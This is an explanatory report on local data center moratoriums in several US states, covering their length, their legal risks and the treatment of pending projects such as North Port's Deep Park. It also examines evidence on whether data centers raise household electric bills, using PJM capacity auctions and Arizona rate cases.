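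The title of the Clarendon ordinance, on the August 10 agenda of the Clarendon County Council (2026), is also odd because it refers to "all other land use or development approvals" without first naming any. The title of Colleton County's ordinance ends with a similar phrase, but after a list that includes conditional use approvals. Clarendon may have borrowed the wording and dropped the list. A developer's lawyer would notice the omission, although the body of an ordinance matters more than its title.

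A moratorium can also be too broad. A freeze on every permit "related to" a data center could delay a new roof or a safety repair at one that already operates. Mattoon made clear that existing businesses could keep operating, but York County's first vote, on June 15, left residents less certain. QTS was already building a nine-building data center near Lake Wylie, and neighbors interviewed in WSOC-TV's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026) did not know whether the pause would affect it. The county could have prevented this confusion by adding a sentence to the ordinance about projects under construction.

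### How long a pause should last

Thirteen South Carolina counties adopted moratoriums between January and early October 2026, six of them in September, according to O'Toole (2026), in *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*. The moratoriums vary considerably in length, even though many of the counties had the same aim.

| South Carolina government | Length | Stage |
|---|---|---|
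| Sumter County | 60 days | Emergency ordinance, June |
| Mount Pleasant | 120 days | Still advancing on October 5 |
| Colleton County | Six months | First reading in May, later adopted |
| Clarendon County | Six months | Adopted by early October |
| York County | Nine months | Adopted July 13 |
| Greenwood and Spartanburg counties | 12 months | Adopted by July |
| Fairfield County | 12 months | First reading in July |

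The figures for Colleton, Greenwood and Spartanburg come from Blythewood Online's *SC counties are enacting data center moratoriums* (2026).

A short pause does less harm to developers and is easier to defend in court. It also puts pressure on staff to finish the new rules. But if the pause ends before those rules are ready, the old code applies again. In Mount Pleasant, some data centers could then again win approval in two kinds of district without further public input.

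Sumter County's timeline helps show how much time a council needs. Its council adopted a 60-day emergency pause on June 23 so that staff could update the zoning code, according to Govly's *June 23 2026 Sumter County Council regular meeting* (2026). The Sumter Item's *Sumter County Council passes data center ordinance meant to address public concerns* (2026) reports that the council gave final approval to data center standards on October 27, 126 days after adopting the pause. The original pause would have ended about two months too early, and a 120-day pause like Mount Pleasant's would have ended six days too early.

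South Carolina's procedure explains part of the delay. A county can pass an emergency ordinance in a single vote, but that ordinance expires after 60 days. An ordinary county ordinance needs three readings at separate meetings, according to the Colleton story *South Carolina county passes first reading on data center moratorium*. A council with a 120-day pause therefore has to finish its study early enough to vote on the findings before the pause ends.

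York's planning committee chose nine months to give staff time to finish their research, according to WRHI's *York County Planning & Zoning Committee Recommends 9-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Fairfield's council chairman, Clarence Gilbert, promised town halls during the county's 12-month pause. The county administrator, Vic Carpenter, said courts generally accept pauses of six to 12 months, as reported in Blythewood Online's *Fairfield Council passes first reading on one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). Carpenter was defending a 12-month proposal, and a judge would still look at how the county used the time.

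Opponents of data centers tend to want longer pauses. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to learn about the issue and take part. Montgomery County allowed 18 months because it was waiting for state and county studies. That is a fair reason, but it makes the county's schedule depend partly on work the county doesn't control.

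An ordinance can make a long pause less burdensome by ending it early if the new rules are ready. Clay County (2026), in Florida, limited its pause to 12 months, or less if its new rules take effect sooner. This seems better than a fixed 12 months, since the county has no reason to keep turning away applicants once it has rules for judging them.

Most councils also want a way to extend the pause if the study runs late. York's council can do this by resolution, which usually takes one vote instead of three readings. That prevents a lapse but gives residents and developers less warning. North Carolina is stricter and lets a local government extend a moratorium only if it has taken all reasonable steps it promised and new facts justify more time.

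### Writing down the reasons

A developer who sues over a moratorium will probably argue that it is arbitrary or that the council only wanted to block one project. Written reasons for the moratorium help the council show that it was planning, and residents can check them later.

Savannah's ordinance gives the city's reasons in "whereas" clauses, before the definitions and restrictions. It ends automatically, and it sets objective standards for exceptions, so an applicant does not have to depend on the council's goodwill.

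Boone, North Carolina, tied its pause to decisions it had already made. The staff report from the Town of Boone (2026) discusses the town's climate action plan and its long-range plan, Boone Next, and attaches minutes from the February 25 council meeting. These records make it harder to argue that officials invented their concerns when a developer appeared. But the request was very broad. It covered "crypto-mining, data processing, data centers, and other similar uses", which could include many ordinary offices that process data.

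North Carolina law requires four written statements in a moratorium ordinance:

- the problem, the alternatives the government considered and why they were inadequate
- the approvals that will stop, and how stopping them will address the problem
- the end date, and why the pause needs to last that long
- what the government will do during the pause, and when

A pause longer than 60 days also needs a public hearing with about two weeks' notice, according to a June presentation by the City of Charlotte (2026). Charlotte held its hearing on May 26, adopted a 150-day pause on June 8 and expected recommendations from a council committee in late summer. The council would then have roughly two months to act before the pause ends on November 5.

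The fourth statement, the schedule, is the most useful to residents because it lets them see whether the work is on track. The first is probably the hardest to write well, because the council has to explain why it could not change the zoning code right away. Saying that data centers are controversial does not explain this.

North Carolina's law does not bind Mount Pleasant, but the town could have met much of its standard. The town's code had a specific gap, and 120 days was plausibly enough time to fix it, though tight. Mayor Will Haynie made the pause harder to defend by promising the result in advance. He said hyperscale data centers "are not going to be coming to Mount Pleasant" and that the moratorium would make sure of it. A 120-day pause cannot guarantee that, and a developer could quote the mayor as evidence that the town had decided before the study began.

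## What a pause does to projects already under review, in North Port and elsewhere

A pause is easiest to apply before a developer files an application. After that, blocking the project can lead to a lawsuit, while letting it proceed can defeat the purpose of the pause. North Port, a fast-growing city of about 100,000 in Sarasota County, Florida, faced this choice with its first data center proposal. The application arrived on the evening of July 20, 2026, a day before the city commission began discussing a moratorium.

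### The Deep Park project

The applicant, North Port Holdings 300 LLC, wants to build seven buildings totaling 896,000 square feet, of which about 123,200 would be offices. They would cover 112 acres of Deep Park, a larger development north of Interstate 75 that would also include housing and shops. According to the City of North Port's *Data Center Application Info*, the city's comprehensive plan has designated the area an "employment epicenter" since 2002, and its zoning allows light and heavy industry, warehouses and offices. The company filed a site and development plan, which is harder for officials to refuse than a rezoning request.

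Residents still lack some basic facts about the project. Doleatto (2026), in *New North Port Data Center Filings Detail Water Use, Wetland Impacts*, found that the company's revised application contains no definite power figure and does not clearly identify the cooling technology. Suncoast Searchlight's *Seven hours, 400 comments, packed City Hall* gives an estimate of 50 MW, which Commissioner David Duval said was roughly enough for every home in the city.

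The 50 MW estimate looks low for buildings with about 773,000 square feet of floor area, excluding offices. Bommarito gives 200 to 400 watts per square foot for hyperscale data centers, which would put these buildings at 155 to 309 MW. The company may plan to use much less power per square foot, or the estimate may cover only a first phase.

### From a full stop to a partial one

At first, the commissioners planned to stop the project completely. On July 21 they voted unanimously to schedule a vote on an 18-month moratorium that would cover applications already submitted (Lechtenstein, 2026, *North Port headed towards data center moratorium*). City staff would not release details of the application, citing a Florida law that keeps companies' relocation and expansion plans confidential.

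The commissioners disagreed about how long the pause should last. Demetrius Petrow wanted 18 months to rewrite the city code, which did not define a large-scale data center. Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon preferred six months and worried that the city might "inadvertently prevent" valuable projects, according to WGCU's *North Port City Commissioners to continue talks regarding data center moratorium* (2026).

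Hundreds of people came to the hearing on August 31, and the vote came nearly seven hours after the first public comment. Opponents talked about water, power bills, noise, diesel fumes and damage to the Myakka River watershed, and some wanted a permanent ban. Suncoast Searchlight counted more than 400 comments, three of which favored the data center. Bookstein (2026), in *In North Port, hundreds protest data centers*, reported over 180 comments and voicemails and noted that many seemed to follow the same script.

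The data center's few supporters mainly argued two points. They said a data center adds a lot of taxable property without adding many residents who need city services. They also said the city had set the land aside for employers more than twenty years earlier, and that nothing in the application showed the project to be "hyperscale" or dangerous. John Krebsbach, the only supporter to speak in person, asked the city to at least consider the benefits, and the crowd booed.

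City staff had sent the application back as insufficient, and the company resubmitted it online minutes into the hearing. City Attorney Michael Fuino warned that halting a project already in the application process could bring a long and expensive lawsuit that the city would struggle to win. He said applicants ordinarily get a chance to fix the problems that staff find, and a complete halt would take that chance away.

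The commission then voted 4–1 for a moratorium that only partly stops the project. Petrow cast the one vote against it because he wanted the pause to stop the application entirely (Doleatto, 2026, *North Port Advances 18-Month Data Center Moratorium*).

### What the compromise allows

Under the version that passed on first reading, the city would accept no new data center applications for 18 months. Staff could keep checking the Deep Park application and telling the company what was missing. The company could correct those problems and move on to technical review. But the city could not give final approval until the pause ended.

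The moratorium would let review of the pending project continue but block its final approval. Suncoast Searchlight calls this an "exception" for the project, and Bookstein calls it a "carve-out", but both terms fit only the review. Doleatto more precisely describes a freeze on new applications and on final approval of the pending one.

A clause on the ordinance's sixth page also exempts construction on property affected by Hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, in order to comply with a state law. Duval asked whether it would cover the data center site, and Fuino said he did not know. "How can we vote on this moratorium and not know whether this exemption applies?" Duval asked. If the site qualifies, the moratorium would not apply to the project that prompted it.

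The compromise may delay the company by less than 18 months. Florida Power & Light, the local utility, told a city workshop on September 3 that it first studies how each large customer would affect its system, a step that usually takes six to nine months. That study and the city's technical review could both be done during the pause.

The larger uncertainty is which rules would apply when the pause ends. Bookstein reports that the city would spend the 18 months writing tougher standards for water, power and noise, and that the developer would have to meet them before final approval. If so, the company could spend months preparing plans under the old code and then have to redo them. If the company could instead insist on being reviewed under the old code, the pause would delay the project without making it meet the tougher standards.

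Florida law also generally gives a city 120 days to decide on a complete application, or 180 if the decision requires a hearing, unless the applicant agrees to more time. A developer could argue that reviewing a complete application and then holding it for the rest of an 18-month pause breaks this rule. The deadline is counted from the day the application is complete, so the city has more time as long as staff keep finding real gaps in it.

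### After the first vote

The commission scheduled its second and final vote for September 22. In mid-November, the city's information page linked to a recording of that meeting and listed the data center discussion as starting almost three hours in, but did not give the result. Anyone deciding whether to buy, build or object nearby can ask the city clerk whether there is a signed ordinance.

The same page listed the application as still waiting for the company to correct insufficiencies. Either staff had found problems with the August 31 version too, or the city had not updated the page. In either case, Deep Park had not been approved.

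### When a filed project is safe from new rules

A vested right is a developer's legal right to finish a project under the rules in force when the right began, even if those rules later change. States differ on when it begins. Texas and Washington generally apply the rules in force when the developer files an application. In many other states, the right begins only after the developer has a building permit and has spent substantial money in reliance on it.

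Florida courts ask whether the owner relied in good faith on something the government did, and then spent or committed so much that changing the rules would be very unfair. Buying land because of its zoning is usually not enough. North Port Holdings bought dozens of parcels in 2022 for $1.74 million, according to Doleatto, but the city had not approved a data center on them, so by this test alone the company's case looks weak.

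The pending-ordinance rule, which Florida lawyers also call "zoning in progress", lets a local government refuse an application that conflicts with an ordinance it is already preparing. This keeps developers from rushing applications through before the final vote. In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), a Florida appeals court required "active and documented efforts" toward the new ordinance, so a planning director's private intentions are not enough.

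In North Port, the company first applied the day before the commissioners voted to pursue a moratorium, so it can argue that no new rule was pending when it applied. But it submitted the revised application on August 31, almost six weeks after the vote, and the city could argue that the later date counts because the first version was insufficient.

Other Florida governments have drawn the line in different places.

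| Place | Treatment of filed projects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pasco County | Pause reaches back to May 27, when the county first advertised the hearing | The Double Branch proposal cannot proceed |
| Palm Beach County (as proposed) | Stops applications that staff have not yet found sufficient | An incomplete filing gives no protection |
| City of Lakeland (as proposed) | Stops processing and review as well as approval | Staff work on applications stops |
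| North Port (first reading) | Allows review but not final approval | Deep Park can advance but not finish |
| Citrus County (as proposed) | Leaves out a rezoning filed before commissioners began discussing a pause | The Holder Industrial Park request continues |
| DeSoto County | Leaves out pending rezonings | A project of more than 800 acres can advance |

The Pasco entry comes from Tampa Bay Beacons' *Pasco unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026), and the Lakeland entry comes from the city's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026). Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow* describes the Citrus proposal.

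Pasco's date is easy to defend because developers had public notice that a pause was coming. Palm Beach County's staff report, *Large-Scale Data Center Moratorium* (2026), sets out a test that prevents developers from securing their place with a hasty filing. Under that test, North Port could have stopped Deep Park completely. But it gives staff a lot of power, since they decide when an application is sufficient.

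DeSoto commissioners left pending rezonings out of the moratorium on their attorney's advice, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). This did not guarantee the project's approval. In late October, WGCU reported another setback for a data center in the county under the headline *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (2026). A council can leave a project out of a pause and still refuse it on its merits if the project needs a rezoning or another approval that officials may deny.

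Outside Florida, state law sometimes determines whether a pause applies to projects already under review. In North Carolina, a moratorium generally cannot stop a project that has a valid building permit or a special use permit application that the local government has already accepted as complete. Charlotte therefore tells developers that projects exempt under state law may continue during its pause. Savannah, Georgia, wrote a vested-rights section into its own ordinance, which gives permit staff a rule to follow when a developer claims to be exempt.

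### When a delay counts as taking property

The Fifth Amendment requires governments to pay for private property they take for public use. A rule that restricts the use of land severely enough can also count as a taking, even if the owner keeps the land. The US Supreme Court has explained in two decisions how this applies to a temporary halt.

After a flood destroyed a church's campground, Los Angeles County temporarily prohibited building there. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government owes compensation for the time it was in force, even if the government later repeals it. The justices did not decide whether the county had taken the campground, and a California court later found that it had not.

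*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned two moratoriums that stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for a total of 32 months while officials wrote a regional plan. Landowners argued that a complete halt was automatically a taking, however short. The Court disagreed, 6–3, and held that judges must weigh the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action. But it added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

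A data center moratorium is usually milder than either of these because it blocks only one use of the land. During North Port's pause, the company could still seek approval for warehouses, offices or housing, so it would have trouble showing that the city had taken all use of the land. It could still claim that the delay had cost it money.

Florida's Bert Harris Act is a greater risk for the city because it can require compensation for a burden too small to be a constitutional taking. An owner without a vested right can sometimes base a claim on a reasonably foreseeable use of the land. The act generally excludes temporary effects, but a restriction on development that lasts more than one year may qualify. North Port's 18-month pause would exceed one year, while the one-year pauses in Pasco and DeSoto counties would not unless the counties extended them.

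Extensions can push other pauses past a year too. On October 26, Charlotte's council extended its 150-day moratorium to as late as October 18, 2027, just over 16 months in total. The Supreme Court's remark about pauses of more than a year applies in North Carolina, though the Bert Harris Act does not.

### Florida's two state laws

Senate Bill 180, which Florida passed in 2025 after the hurricanes, limits local control over development. As enacted, it covers the counties in the federal disaster declarations for Debby, Helene or Milton, along with the cities inside them. Until October 1, 2027, these governments may not do any of the following:

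- adopt a moratorium on construction, reconstruction or redevelopment of property damaged by the storms
- make their comprehensive plans or land development rules "more restrictive or burdensome"
- make their procedures for reviewing and approving projects more restrictive or burdensome

Any measure that breaks these rules is void from the start, and residents and business owners may sue to enforce them.

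North Port's hurricane clause deals with the first rule. The other two are broader because they apply whether or not a storm damaged the site. A developer could argue that an 18-month freeze on applications is a more burdensome procedure for every site in the city. Developers could also use that argument against the new noise and water standards that the pause is supposed to give the city time to write. A moratorium adopted on September 22, 2026 would run until March 2028, so the commission could wait until after October 1, 2027 to adopt those standards.

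Under Senate Bill 484, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed on May 7, 2026, local governments "shall maintain the authority" the law grants them over planning and land development rules for "large load customers", meaning very big users of electricity. Florence (2026), in *Preparing Putnam County for Large-Scale Data Center Development*, quotes this provision to support a six-month pause in Putnam County. Florence, who was running for the county commission, also warned that the law does not authorize an outright ban and that any local rule must be reasonable enough to survive in court.

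SB 180 and SB 484 can conflict. Palm Beach County staff argue that the county's moratorium is consistent with SB 180 because lawmakers passed SB 484 later. Courts often prefer the newer and more specific law, and SB 484 deals directly with big electricity users. But SB 484 preserves only the authority "granted by law", and a developer could argue that SB 180 had already reduced that authority. The provision of SB 484 that Florence quotes also does not expressly mention moratoriums. Palm Beach County has the better argument for very large projects, but it could still lose.

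The legal protection for a city's pause is weaker for smaller projects. SB 484 defines a large-scale data center as one with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 MW, averaged over 15 minutes. The estimate for Deep Park is exactly 50 MW, so if the company stated a peak of 49 MW, it might argue that SB 484 does not protect the city's pause. North Port therefore has a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to find out how much power the project would use.

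### Indiantown waits for legal advice

The village council in Indiantown, in Martin County on the other side of the state, postponed its decision on a proposed moratorium to get legal guidance first (Breckenridge, 2026, *Indiantown council delays data center moratorium, fires village manager*). At about the same time, North Port's commissioners advanced an ordinance containing an exemption that their own attorney could not fully explain.

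A council that takes more time to write a moratorium can produce one that is more likely to survive a court challenge. But developers can file applications in the meantime, and rules like Citrus County's could exempt those applications from the pause. A council can reduce this risk by publicly directing staff to prepare a moratorium and announcing a cutoff date while its lawyers draft it. Whether a Florida court would accept that date depends on how far work on the moratorium had advanced.

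On October 27, Martin County's commissioners voted 4–0 to adopt a one-year moratorium (Sutton 2026, *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*). The pause probably does not apply inside Indiantown, which could become more attractive to developers who can no longer apply in the surrounding county.

### Lawsuits over moratoriums

The lawsuit that led Hill County, Texas, to withdraw its pause was mainly about the county's powers and had little to do with whether the pause was fair to a project already under way. It ended in a settlement, so it set no precedent for other Texas counties, though it may make them more cautious.

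Developers can also sue when there is no moratorium. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone land for a data center. The landowners and the developer, Related Digital, sued within days, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled within weeks and allowed the project to go ahead. A small government may settle a case it could win because it cannot afford the legal fees.

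Older housing cases are more favorable to local governments. In *WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs* (2004), a Florida appeals court ruled for a city that had temporarily frozen townhouse and apartment development while it revised its rules. The freeze had delayed a developer's plans, but the court accepted it as a reasonable planning measure and rejected the claim that it was a taking. North Port could cite the case to defend its pause, though the decision predates SB 180 by two decades.

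## Checking the claim that data centers raise electric bills

Data centers have raised household electric bills in some places and may have lowered them in others. The best evidence of an increase comes from PJM, which runs the grid in Maryland, twelve other states and Washington, D.C. Demand there has outgrown the supply of power plants. National studies, which mostly use data from before 2025, tend to find that prices fell where demand grew. A council that cites higher bills as a reason for a pause needs to know which of these patterns applies to its own utility.

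### How a data center changes a household's bill

A utility usually charges a data center for equipment that serves only that customer, such as a dedicated substation. But a large project can also require new transmission lines elsewhere, and utilities generally spread the cost of the shared grid over all their customers. If a regulated utility builds a power plant to supply a data center, it recovers the cost, plus a profit, over several decades. If the data center closes early, other customers may have to cover what it would have paid.

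Where utilities buy electricity in a regional market, extra demand can raise the price of all the electricity sold there, including the power that homes use. It can also raise capacity prices, which power plants receive for being available when demand peaks, even if they don't run.

A data center can lower bills by spreading a utility's fixed costs over more electricity sales. For example, if a utility spends $1 billion a year on wires, plants and other fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, its fixed costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center of about 230 MW, running nonstop, would buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average would fall if serving the data center added less than $200 million a year in fixed costs, and rise if it added more. An added $100 million would bring the average to about 9.2 cents, and an added $300 million would bring it to about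 10.8 cents.

Tucson Electric Power makes this argument in *Large energy users support affordable energy for everyone*. It says big customers pay less per kilowatt-hour but still contribute more to a system that serves everyone. That helps households only if the contribution exceeds the cost those customers add. Even then, household rates may not fall with the average, because regulators divide costs among classes of customers and may assign too little to data centers.

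### PJM's capacity prices

PJM buys capacity at auction for a year that runs from June through May. It forecasts peak demand, adds a safety margin, and accepts the cheapest offers from power plants until it has enough. Every plant it accepts gets the same price. A higher demand forecast can therefore raise the payment to all of them, including plants that were already serving homes.

Prices rose more than elevenfold in four auctions, according to State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026).

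| Year covered | Price per MW per day |
|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 |

Temporary price caps kept the last three prices from going higher. In one of those auctions, the cap saved $3.2 billion, Utility Dive reported.

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates data centers' share of each auction's cost by comparing that cost with what it would have been without their demand. For the July 2026 auction, its president, Joseph Bowring, put that share at $6.3 billion of $16.4 billion, or 38 percent. Over the last four auctions, their share was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the total, according to Utility Dive.

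These estimates of what data centers added to the auctions' cost depend on how much supply was available. The same demand would have cost less if more new power plants had been built. The New Jersey investigation found that investors were reluctant to build, partly because PJM was considering major changes to its market and nobody knew how much data center demand would materialize. So data centers were a large cause of the increase, but slow construction and uncertain market rules made their effect worse.

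In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion in costs to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for data centers not yet built, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel some of them, customers will have paid to reserve power that those data centers never use. PJM staff have suggested requiring utilities to ask whether a developer has filed the same project elsewhere, and requiring large customers to post financial security.

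### What that could cost one household

The monitor's $6.3 billion can be converted into a rough monthly cost using the population PJM serves, which Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025) puts at more than 67 million.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Annual capacity cost attributed to data centers | $6.3 billion |
| Households' part, assuming they pay 40 percent | $2.52 billion |
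| Number of households, assuming 2.5 people in each | 26.8 million |
| Cost per household | $94 a year, or about $8 a month |

The 40 percent is close to households' share of electricity use nationwide. Businesses, including the data centers themselves, would pay the rest.

A different method gives a similar answer. Dividing $6.3 billion by the 138,318 MW of capacity that PJM bought gives about $45.50 a year per kilowatt. According to UniSource Energy Services, an Arizona utility, a typical home uses 884 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 1.2 kilowatts. If a home in PJM used the same amount and drew twice its average at peak times, its share would be about $9 a month.

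Both calculations assume that customers pay the full auction price. PJM (2026) cautions that many do not, because their utilities own power plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts. If these arrangements shielded a third of a household's capacity cost from the auction price, the $8 would fall to just over $5. The effect will also vary by state and utility, as Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs* points out.

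The estimate applies to bills from June 2028 through May 2029. It covers all existing and expected data centers in the region, so one new project would account for only a small part of it. It also leaves out transmission lines, the price of the electricity itself and any savings from spreading fixed costs.

### Studies that found lower prices

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research lab, compared electricity prices and use across states from 2019 through 2024. After inflation, prices fell in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose where it shrank. According to the American Public Power Association, the pattern remained in a statistical analysis that separated the effect of demand from other influences. The study measured growth in all electricity use, not only use by data centers.

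A comparison like this can get cause and effect backwards. Developers look for cheap power, so low prices may attract data centers instead of resulting from them. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026) tries to solve this problem with a map of the interstate highways planned in 1947. Data centers tend to be near those routes, but a plan that old should have little effect on today's electricity prices except through population and economic activity, which the study controlled for. The study could therefore use the map to isolate differences in data center capacity that weren't caused by local power prices.

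EPRI found that doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5 percent when demand was held fixed, an approach that may leave out some of the effect of extra demand on prices. The study covered data centers from 2015 to 2024, when doubling capacity often meant adding a small amount to an already small base. EPRI is a research institute funded largely by electric utilities, which profit from selling more power, but its method is stronger than a simple comparison of states.

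Another study, a Georgia Tech working paper, found slightly higher retail rates on average in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) by the energy consultancy E3. E3 says more work is needed before applying that result to today's much larger clusters of data centers.

### Why the findings differ

Timing explains part of the disagreement. The Lawrence Berkeley study ends in 2024, before PJM's first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. Average national retail prices rose 2.5 percent more than inflation in 2025, after years of roughly keeping pace with it, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. The increase has many possible causes, but it suggests that results from earlier years may no longer hold.

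The effect of growing demand on rates also varies by region. E3 reports that recent research by Lawrence Berkeley found little sign that it raised rates, except in PJM. Utilities with spare capacity in their plants and wires can sell more power without building much, and each new customer helps pay for the existing system. Once that capacity runs out, further growth requires new equipment at today's prices. In PJM's market, a shortage also raises what customers pay for existing plants. In Arizona, where the big utilities own many of their plants, new costs mostly reach customers later, when regulators approve new rates.

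Data centers are also becoming large enough to change the national results, so past savings are a poor guide to the effects of future growth. They use about 4.5 percent of US electricity, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects that share to reach between 9.5 and 15 percent by the end of the decade (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

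### What Tucson's rate case shows about causes

In a rate case, a utility asks regulators for new prices. Other parties can challenge its spending, a judge recommends a decision, and in Arizona the Corporation Commission votes on it. Attorney General Kris Mayes cited two such cases, from Tucson Electric Power (TEP) and Arizona Public Service (APS), when she called for a statewide pause. She said the need to serve existing and planned data centers had partly driven both requests.

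Tucson Electric Power (TEP) asked for a 13 percent increase in 2025. The judge recommended a version that would have raised average residential bills by 11.2 percent (Kunichoff (2026), in *TEP rate case*). On November 17, 2026, the commission approved an increase of about $13 a month for most homes, starting December 1 (Cree (2026), in *Tucson Electric Power bills going up*).

The new rates pay for about $950 million of the $1.7 billion TEP has invested since 2021, plus roughly $350 million for a large battery, according to secwatch.observer's *Arizona regulators approve TEP rate hike* (2026), an automated summary of the company's securities filing. A battery can serve homes, mines and data centers, so no single group of customers caused its whole cost. Arizona regulators also decided how much profit TEP could earn, and that part of the bill doesn't depend on who uses the power.

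Project Blue was not part of the rate case. TEP said the case covered its costs only through December 31, 2024, and that the project is paying for its own substation (De Leon, 2026, *Regulators approve TEP rate increase and yearly rate reviews*). Mayes's claim is therefore hard to support for Project Blue, the best-known data center in TEP's area. Other large customers may still have added to TEP's costs, but they are mainly mines and manufacturers (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2026, *ACC large load data center workshop highlights*).

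Project Blue could still affect future bills through the rate updates that TEP will now make every year. Large business customers warned that TEP was seeking a 55 percent increase in its transmission rates from 2026 to 2027, which they said would go straight into the first update. They did not blame data centers for the increase, but a council that sees an increase like this should ask what the new transmission lines are for.

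Mayes's office had proposed a special rate for data centers, but TEP objected that the evidence in the case did not support one. The commission instead gave the parties 180 days to propose when TEP must study the cost of serving very large customers. The regulators therefore did not find that data centers had raised household rates, but they have not yet seen the study that could answer the question.

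### The dispute over APS

APS, Arizona's largest utility, asked the Arizona Corporation Commission to raise rates by about 14 percent for homes and 45 percent for extra-large users, a group that includes data centers (Blasius (2026), in *APS electrical rate case nears decision, with a 14% residential increase*). The commission had not yet voted in early December. Chenoweth (2026), in *Arizona Corporation Commission must put Arizonans first*, expected it to decide before two newly elected members take office in January.

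APS mainly blames the price of equipment. Overhead wires cost 87 percent more in 2025 than in 2021, and some transformers almost 90 percent more, a spokesperson said in KNAU's *APS* (2026). APS also wants to pay for fire-resistant equipment and for power plant upgrades to meet summer demand, according to Axios' *APS seeks 14% rate hike; Mayes calls it 'outrageous'* (2025). Homes would need some of this even without data centers, though a larger grid also needs more transformers.

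Mayes says households are subsidizing large users. But the expert her office hired argued that APS needed only a 3 percent increase, and emphasized profits that cost customers about $524 million a year more than necessary (Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Files Expert Testimony*). If the expert is right, much of the disputed increase comes from shareholder returns, and a pause on data centers would not remove that part.

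The 45 percent request gives her claim some support. APS says the higher rate would ensure that data centers "continue to pay their full cost of service", but such a large increase suggests that their current rate no longer covers that cost. General inflation may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because homes face a smaller increase. In October Mayes asked the commission to investigate whether APS customers had subsidized data centers and other large users (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Urges Arizona Corporation Commission to Investigate*).

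Around the same time, the advocacy group Climate Power publicized a 12News analysis that tied roughly $587 million in APS costs to large energy users (Climate Power's *ACC Chair Kevin Thompson’s Industry Ties Raise Questions*). That figure covers factories as well as data centers, and the costs are a subsidy only if someone else pays them.

APS also wants to update its rates yearly, and argues in *Understanding Formula Rates* that this would let it charge new large users directly for the costs they create. In the TEP case, Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opposed yearly updates because waiting between increases gives a utility a reason to control its spending. Yearly updates could pass new costs to data centers sooner, but only if regulators divide those costs correctly; otherwise, households would also start paying the wrong share sooner.

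### Large-load tariffs and company promises

A large-load tariff is a set of special rates and contract terms for very big electricity users. It is meant to make a data center pay the costs it causes, even if it uses less power than planned or leaves early.

| Term | Risk it covers | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for dedicated equipment | The project's own substation and lines | Upgrades elsewhere on the grid |
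| Minimum monthly bill | Lower use than planned | Costs left after the contract ends |
| Termination fee | Early closure | A company that cannot pay |
| Upfront deposit or guarantee | Unpaid bills and fees | Losses larger than the deposit |
| Bring-your-own-power requirement | New power plants | Use of the shared grid and backup power |

Project Blue's contract includes several of these terms. It lasts ten years, sets a minimum monthly bill and termination fees, and requires the customer to pay for infrastructure built specifically for the project, according to Hoodline's *Arizona Corporation Commission approves TEP's energy supply deal* (2025). TEP says it will charge the data center the full rate for its largest customers.

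Commissioner Rachel Walden voted against the contract because she wanted a longer term and more money upfront. Her objection is strong because a power plant or transmission line can take 30 years or more to pay off. If Project Blue closed in its eleventh year, TEP would need another buyer for up to 286 MW. In a February complaint, the Arizona Attorney General's Office (2026) objected that such an agreement let the parties change the rate schedule without notifying regulators or the public.

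Almost everyone accepts that large users should pay for all the costs they cause. All sides at an April workshop, including the data center industry, agreed on this, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Chairman Myers* (2026). Márquez Peterson said in November that customers were now "asking for proof" (Howland (2026), in *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*).

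There is still little proof that data centers pay enough to keep other customers' bills from rising. A contract can require a data center to pay, but it takes later bills and a cost study to tell whether the payments were enough. Voluntary promises, such as the Ratepayer Protection Pledge that President Trump promoted to governors, provide even less assurance until regulators write them into a tariff or contract they can enforce.

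Tariffs like these also do little about regional capacity prices. A data center in PJM can pay all of its own costs and still raise the price its neighbors pay for existing plants. The market monitor wants to require new data centers to bring their own generation or buy capacity separately under 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. That would address the cause of the higher prices more directly than a minimum monthly bill.

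### Whether the grid can keep up

PJM's capacity shortage is also a reliability problem. PJM aims to have enough power plants that a shortage forces it to cut off customers no more than about once in ten years. The auction for 2026–27 secured only 139 MW more than that goal requires. The next auction fell 6,623 MW short, and PJM (2025) said this was the first time the entire region had fallen short. The July 2026 auction also fell short.

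Missing the target leaves PJM with less room for error in a heat wave or when several plants fail at once, but it does not make blackouts certain. Some of the demand in PJM's forecast may never arrive, and PJM has planned a separate "backstop" auction to buy more power.

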